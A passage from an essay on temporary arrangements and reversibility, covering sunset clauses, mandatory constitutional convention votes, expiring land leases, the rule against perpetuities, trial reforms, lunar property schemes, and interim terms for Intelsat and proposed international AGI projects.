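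But legislators often renew temporary laws out of habit. On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The Act would expire after six months unless renewed, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until permanent legislation replaced it in 2001. Roy Jenkins, the minister who introduced it, later wrote that he would have been horrified in 1974 to learn that it would still be law nearly two decades later.

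The sociologist Paddy Hillyard reported in *Suspect Community* (1993) that police had detained about 7,000 people under Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act by the end of 1991 and released 86% of them without taking any action. The detentions may still have disrupted some attacks, so these figures alone don't show that the Act was useless. But Parliament had little reason to find out whether it worked. A minister who let the Act lapse would have taken the blame for the next bomb, and most of the people it burdened were Irish, a small minority of voters.

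If legislators have a 20% chance of refusing each annual renewal of a bad law, the law has about a 0.3% chance of lasting 26 years. If the chance of refusal is only 2%, the law has a 59% chance of lasting that long. The value of requiring renewal therefore depends heavily on how seriously legislators take the vote.

American surveillance law had a more mixed history. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two several times. The government used one of those two to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, a practice Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. When the provision next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. Both provisions lapsed in 2020. The 2015 deadline gave critics leverage because legislators had learned important facts from Snowden's disclosures since the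 last vote.

### Asking voters at fixed intervals

Some American states let voters, rather than legislators, decide whether to review their constitution. Ballotpedia's *Mandatory vote about holding a statewide constitutional convention* lists 14 states whose constitutions automatically put the question on the ballot. Five hold the vote every ten years, Michigan every 16, and the rest every 20, which is close to Jefferson's 19. If voters reject a convention, the constitution stays in force, which avoids the risk that a good constitution will lapse.

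Automatic votes on whether to hold a state constitutional convention once led to conventions fairly often. Dinan (2022), in *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions*, counted 250 state conventions in American history, 25 of which came from automatic votes. But voters last approved a convention this way in 1984, in Rhode Island. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists 36 votes from 1986 to 2022, none of which produced a convention. Rhode Island voters rejected a convention in 2024, and Michigan voters rejected one in November 2026. An early count of the Michigan vote in WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) had about 76% voting no, compared with 67% in 2010.

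Voters may reject a convention because they like their constitution, or because they can usually amend one provision at a time, which is a more precise way to correct a mistake. Dissatisfied voters may also vote no, because a convention can rewrite everything. Dinan reports that voters fear it would lead to changes they don't want, while organised groups fear losing provisions they value. Suppose a voter sees a 50% chance that a convention will make a change she values at 10 and a 20% chance that it will remove a right she values at 30. Her expected gain is 5 and her expected loss is 6, so she votes no even though she wants the change.

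Officials can also obstruct the device. More people voted for a convention than against it in Hawaii in 1996 and in Maryland in 2010, where 54% were in favour, but neither state held one. According to concon.info, legislators exploited vague wording to argue that the yes side needed a majority of everyone who had voted in the election, including people who skipped the question. Michigan had closed this loophole in 1960, and the following year its voters approved the convention that wrote its present constitution.

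Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote at least every 20 years on whether to hold a constitutional convention, but the legislature has not put the question on the ballot since 1970. In 1994 it asked voters to remove the requirement, and Snider (2026), in *Lawmakers have ignored an Oklahoma constitutional edict for years*, notes that they refused. Governor Kevin Stitt ordered a vote for April 2027 without the legislature, and a former legislator asked the state's Supreme Court to rule that Stitt had no power to do so. The rule relied on legislators to call the vote, and Dinan explains that they resist because a convention might weaken the legislature and give its members new rivals.

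### Titles that end

With a fixed-term title, a town can wait for the term to end instead of buying the land back, and buyers know from the start how long they can rely on the title.

Singapore let the 60-year leases on 191 terraced houses in its Geylang district expire on 31 December 2020. The state took back the land without compensation and planned public housing there. It had announced more than three years earlier that it would not extend the leases. Only 33 of the houses had owners living in them.

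The same policy will be much harder to apply to Singapore's public flats, which the government sells on 99-year leases. About four-fifths of residents live in these flats. The state can enforce an expiry date against a few hundred owners, but it may not want to enforce one against most of the electorate. In 2017, a minister warned buyers not to assume that the state would buy back old flats before their leases ran out. The following year, the government announced a scheme under which owners in some areas could vote to sell their flats back early.

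Hong Kong shows how strong the pressure to renew can become. Britain leased the New Territories for 99 years from 1898, so land leases there had to end by 1997. As the date approached, people worried about long mortgages and investments. Britain and China agreed in 1984 to let the leases run until 2047, and a 2024 law provides for extending most of them by another 50 years without a new purchase payment.

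### Do expiry dates deter investment?

Hong Kong's lenders had a reasonable worry. Suppose a drainage system costs 1,000 and raises a field's income by 100 a year for 20 years. At a discount rate of 5%, these gains are worth 1,246 today, so a permanent owner would build it. A tenant with five years left would receive gains worth 433, which is less than the system costs, and so would leave the field undrained.

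The town can get the drains without giving up the land forever if it pays the tenant for the improvement's remaining value when the lease ends. After five years, the remaining 15 years of gains are worth 1,038, or 813 when discounted to the time of building. The tenant's total return is again 1,246. In the late nineteenth century, English law gave farm tenants a right to compensation for improvements. The town has to value the drains, and it may insist on approving large works first because tenants may build things it doesn't want.

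Uncertainty about renewal does more damage than a known end date. The United States has repeatedly let a tax credit for wind power expire or nearly expire. Developers installed about 13,000 megawatts of wind capacity in 2012, when they expected the credit to end that December, and about 1,100 megawatts in 2013, even though Congress renewed it within days. Some of this drop occurred because developers had rushed to finish projects before the deadline. A legislature can reduce such swings by deciding on renewal well in advance and honouring its promises to people who have already built. The objection therefore supports long notice and compensation more strongly than it supports permanence.

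### Limits on control by the dead

Owners can restrict later generations by leaving instructions as well as by holding land. The English common law's rule against perpetuities limits such instructions. In its classic form, a future interest in property is valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail no later than 21 years after the death of somebody alive when the owner created it. A farmer may leave her field to her daughter for life and then to her daughter's children when they turn 21. She can't leave it to whichever descendant first becomes a doctor, because that might not happen for two centuries.

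The rule usually limits such control to about a hundred years. After that, a living person owns the field outright and can sell or divide it. Families can still own land indefinitely, but each generation can decide what to do with it. The rule also has large gaps. Charities can generally hold property forever, and it doesn't cover some permanent restrictions, such as the easements on Vermont's Hogback Mountain.

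Competition between states has weakened the rule against perpetuities in the United States. Wealthy people can set up a trust in a state where they don't live, so states began to abolish the rule for trusts to attract their business. Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005) that about $100 billion had moved to states without the rule by 2003. Later generations in other states would also live with the results, so the states that gained the business had little reason to consider the harm.

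### Trying a reform first

A trial makes an arrangement easier to reverse because people have adapted to it less by the time they judge it. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for reform by trial in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted *piecemeal engineering*, which changes single institutions to remove particular evils, with *utopian engineering*, which rebuilds a whole society according to a plan.

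Popper argued that reformers learn by comparing what they expected with what happened. If a town changes one rule and its clinic fills with sick people, that rule is probably the cause. If it changes ten rules at once, any of the ten could be responsible, or any of the 45 pairs. A mistake in one institution also does less harm than a mistake in rebuilding a whole society, and is easier to repair. Popper thought that rebuilding a whole society would require a small group with great power. Since any large change upsets many people, the group would have to ignore most complaints, and would miss some that pointed to real mistakes. If the rebuilding took generations, it would also depend on successors who may not want the same society.

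Jacob Barrett and Allen Buchanan, in *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World* (2023), argue that societies need experiments to make progress towards justice because theory alone can't reliably predict which reforms will work. They also address the difficulty of experimenting in societies that are already unjust. Powerful people can choose which reforms to try, stop one that threatens them, and decide what counts as success. The risks may fall on people who had little chance to refuse. For example, a council of landlords could learn a lot from an experiment on poor tenants while treating those tenants badly.

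In one of the clearest trials, Stockholm charged drivers to enter or leave the city centre from January to July 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. The charge then stopped as planned, and most of the traffic returned. Surveys before the trial had put support for the charge at about 36%. In September, after people had seen the results and could compare the city with and without the charge, about 53% of the city's voters supported bringing it back.

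The trial did not make the choice completely neutral. The government had already paid for the cameras, so continuing cost less than starting. Several neighbouring municipalities, whose residents would also pay, held their own votes, and most voters there were opposed. Other trials are misleading because they are temporary. A two-year guaranteed income can't show how many people would leave their jobs if it were permanent.

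Some reforms work only as a whole. Suppose that letting farmers set their own prices does 5 units of harm if one company still buys all the grain, that breaking up the company does 5 units of harm if the state still sets prices, and that doing both brings a gain of 10. A government that tested each change separately would reject both, but it could test them together in one place. China did roughly this after 1980, when it tried a package of market reforms in a few special economic zones, including Shenzhen. A failure there would not have ruined the whole country, though a success is weaker evidence for the reforms than it looks, because a favoured zone may do well partly by attracting money from elsewhere.

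The objection is stronger when a reform works only if everyone adopts it at once. Sweden could not switch gradually to driving on the right, so all traffic changed sides on one morning in September 1967. Parliament had approved the change four years earlier, and Sweden had good evidence from its neighbours, who already drove on the right. There is no such evidence for a reform that no other country has tried and that nobody can test on a small scale. Its supporters may still be right, but Popper's argument is a reason to ask them for much stronger evidence.

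### Property in space

The Moon has not yet been divided up, so people can still choose rules for it before anyone has paid for title to land there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds all the main spacefaring countries. Article II bars any country from appropriating outer space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Article VI makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

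The ban's effect on mining is less clear. In Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights*, the philosopher Rebecca Lowe explains that almost everyone reads the ban as covering private as well as national claims to land. But lawyers disagree about whether it also covers resources removed from the ground. On the permissive reading, a company can own lunar ice just as a fishing crew can own its catch without owning the sea.

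The United States adopted this reading in a 2015 law that lets its citizens own and sell the space resources they extract, while disclaiming national sovereignty. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, also state that extraction does not inherently amount to national appropriation. Signatories also accept "safety zones" around one another's operations, which should end when the operations do. The Accords had 21 signatories in 2022, by Lowe's count, and about 60 by the start of 2026. The stricter Moon Agreement of 1979 has fewer than 20 parties, and Saudi Arabia left it after signing the Accords.

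As of 2026, there is still no agreed legal procedure for allocating a site. A United Nations working group is due to finish recommended principles for space resources in 2027. No company has yet mined the Moon and sold what it found. NASA did sign contracts in 2020 to buy small amounts of lunar soil for between $1 and $15,000, partly to set a precedent, and in 2025 the US Department of Energy agreed to buy three litres of lunar helium-3 for delivery by 2029.

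Waiting for a clash over titles would still be risky, because use can have permanent effects even when nobody holds title. A company that removes the ice from a crater leaves none for later users, whoever owns the crater. The best sites are also small. Martin Elvis, Tony Milligan and Alanna Krolikowski estimated in *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (2016) that the lunar peaks with almost constant sunlight cover about one square kilometre. They pointed out that a telescope on one peak could keep everyone else away, since visitors would disturb it. A safety zone that ends with its operation could also keep others out indefinitely if the operation never ends.

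### Four ways to divide the Moon

*First possession* gives a site to whoever reaches it first. It rewards people who take the risk of going, and it needs no authority to choose between claimants. But it also rewards haste. If a site is worth 100 and five companies have equal chances of winning it, each might spend up to 20 on the race, which could use up the site's entire value. And if nobody could ever revise the result, countries that were poor during the few decades when sites were being claimed would be shut out permanently. Lowe objects that the Soviet Union should not have been able to own the Moon forever just by landing a spacecraft there first.

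An *auction* avoids the race and raises money that everyone could share. But buyers pay very little for benefits that are far away. At a 5% discount rate, a plot that will earn nothing for a century and then 1 million a year sells for about 152,000 today, although it will be worth 20 million in a hundred years. Later people would be no poorer if the sellers invested the money at 5%, because it would grow to 20 million by then. But if the sellers spent it, they would have sold their successors' property for their own benefit. Even a well-invested fund would not let later people change how the owners used the land.

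*Equal shares* sound fairer, and it would make more sense to share the income from the whole Moon than to divide the land. Split among 8 billion people, the surface comes to a little under half a hectare each, and most plots would be almost worthless while a few would contain ice. If people could sell their income shares, those who needed money would sell first, and ownership could become concentrated within a few years. If they could not sell, the shares would still belong only to people alive on the day of the division, unless the scheme kept admitting newcomers.

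Lowe proposes *time-limited rented plots*. People would compete for temporary rights by paying rent, which would rise and fall with demand. They would keep all the profit from using their plots. *How to allocate space rights?* quotes her explanation that they would get part of the rent back if they met conditions based on John Locke's limits on property, such as helping to relieve poverty or conserve resources. The rent would go into a fund that invested in space innovation so that more people could compete for plots later.

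| Scheme | What would become permanent if nobody could revise it |
|---|---|
| First possession | The advantage of whoever could launch first |
| Auction | The outcome of one sale, at prices based on what buyers knew then |
| Equal shares | The list of people who received a share, and any sales they made |
| Rented plots | The rules for rents and rebates, and the fund's control over the money |

Renting leaves the most open to correction, because a mistake about who should hold a plot lasts only until the next competition. But somebody has to decide which uses earn a rebate and when a plot becomes available. If the present tenants came to control the fund, they could grant themselves long terms and low rents. Lowe would leave these details to the system's users. She also expects that particular countries would probably acquire or receive the plots first. That initial allocation would itself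 need justification under Article II, and it could become the permanent part of the scheme.

The scheme also needs a way to remove a tenant who won't leave. For now, a base on the Moon would depend on supplies from Earth, so its home country could cut it off. The home country would lose that power if settlements became self-sufficient and defence stayed easier than attack. The rule that titles end therefore needs to be established before the first settlements become self-sufficient.

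### Interim terms for international bodies

Countries founding an international body face a similar choice. Intelsat, which owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites, began on temporary terms that were later replaced. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, though some important decisions also needed support from its allies. In return, it agreed to negotiate definitive terms later.

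The negotiations began in February 1969, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. The new terms capped the American share of votes at 40% and moved management from Comsat, an American company, to Intelsat itself over a transition that lasted until 1979. The United States had tried to prolong the interim terms, but the interim agreements required it to convene the talks. All parties had expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' bargaining position. The date set for the talks mattered because the other members had more power by then than when they signed the interim agreements.

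Several papers published in January 2026 by the research organisation Forethought apply this model to AGI. *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. It argues for an explicitly interim arrangement with a binding duty to renegotiate, on the grounds that people will design such a government better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. This applies the argument from option value to a constitution. The paper also favours fixed voting shares, so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, but acknowledges that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate.

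Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty with interim terms. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. The draft has no clause for renewing the interim terms or withdrawing from the treaty, and it doesn't specify what would happen if members missed the deadline. Amendments would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52% of the equity on which votes are based, so it could block any amendment.

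The United States might even pass one alone. Under the proposal, companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but would have no votes. If they bought the full 23% and only countries' votes counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The main proposal would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the nine founding members to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits that safeguard.

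Timing is a larger problem, because Intelsat's members renegotiated as the leader's advantage was shrinking, whereas *AGI and World Government* warns that AGI could quickly give its developer overwhelming power. Five years later, the other members might have nothing to bargain with. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States may be less willing to accept interim terms if its dominance is likely to grow. The proposed project would try to preserve the other members' power by giving the leaders of all founding countries access to kill switches in its data centres. It would also split the encrypted AI models between those countries, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures could protect the other members better than a promise to renegotiate, if they still worked against a country with far more advanced technology.

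Changing what happens when talks fail would also help. If the interim terms continue, the country they favour has a reason to let the talks fail. The treaty could instead give the founders equal votes after the deadline, so that the United States would also want an agreement. The United States might refuse to join on those terms, and the other countries would then have to decide how much risk of permanent terms they would accept to have it as a member.

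Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also summarises a proposal for a global convention. Once AI passed certain capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier AI development for a month while countries drafted treaties on the problems that rapid progress would create. They could extend the convention if they needed more time, and could use it to delay other permanent choices, such as claims on resources in space. The proposal sets no general time limit for the treaties and no procedure for renewing or leaving them. Intelsat's members needed four years to settle the terms for a satellite network, so treaties written in a month should probably be short-term. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress that it doesn't plan to continue, which may explain these gaps.

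### When nobody will reverse the choice

The March 1933 law that let Hitler's government legislate without parliament had a sunset clause and was due to expire on 1 April 1937. By then the government had banned all other parties, and a parliament of Nazis and their invited guests renewed the law in 1937 and 1939. In 1943, Hitler extended it himself by decree.

On paper, the clause let later legislators end the arrangement by doing nothing, but the government had by then removed everyone who might have wanted to. An expiry date, a convention vote or a right to renegotiate helps only while someone able to reverse the choice is still willing to. When an arrangement lets its holders choose who will review it, even an early review date should add very little to *r*.
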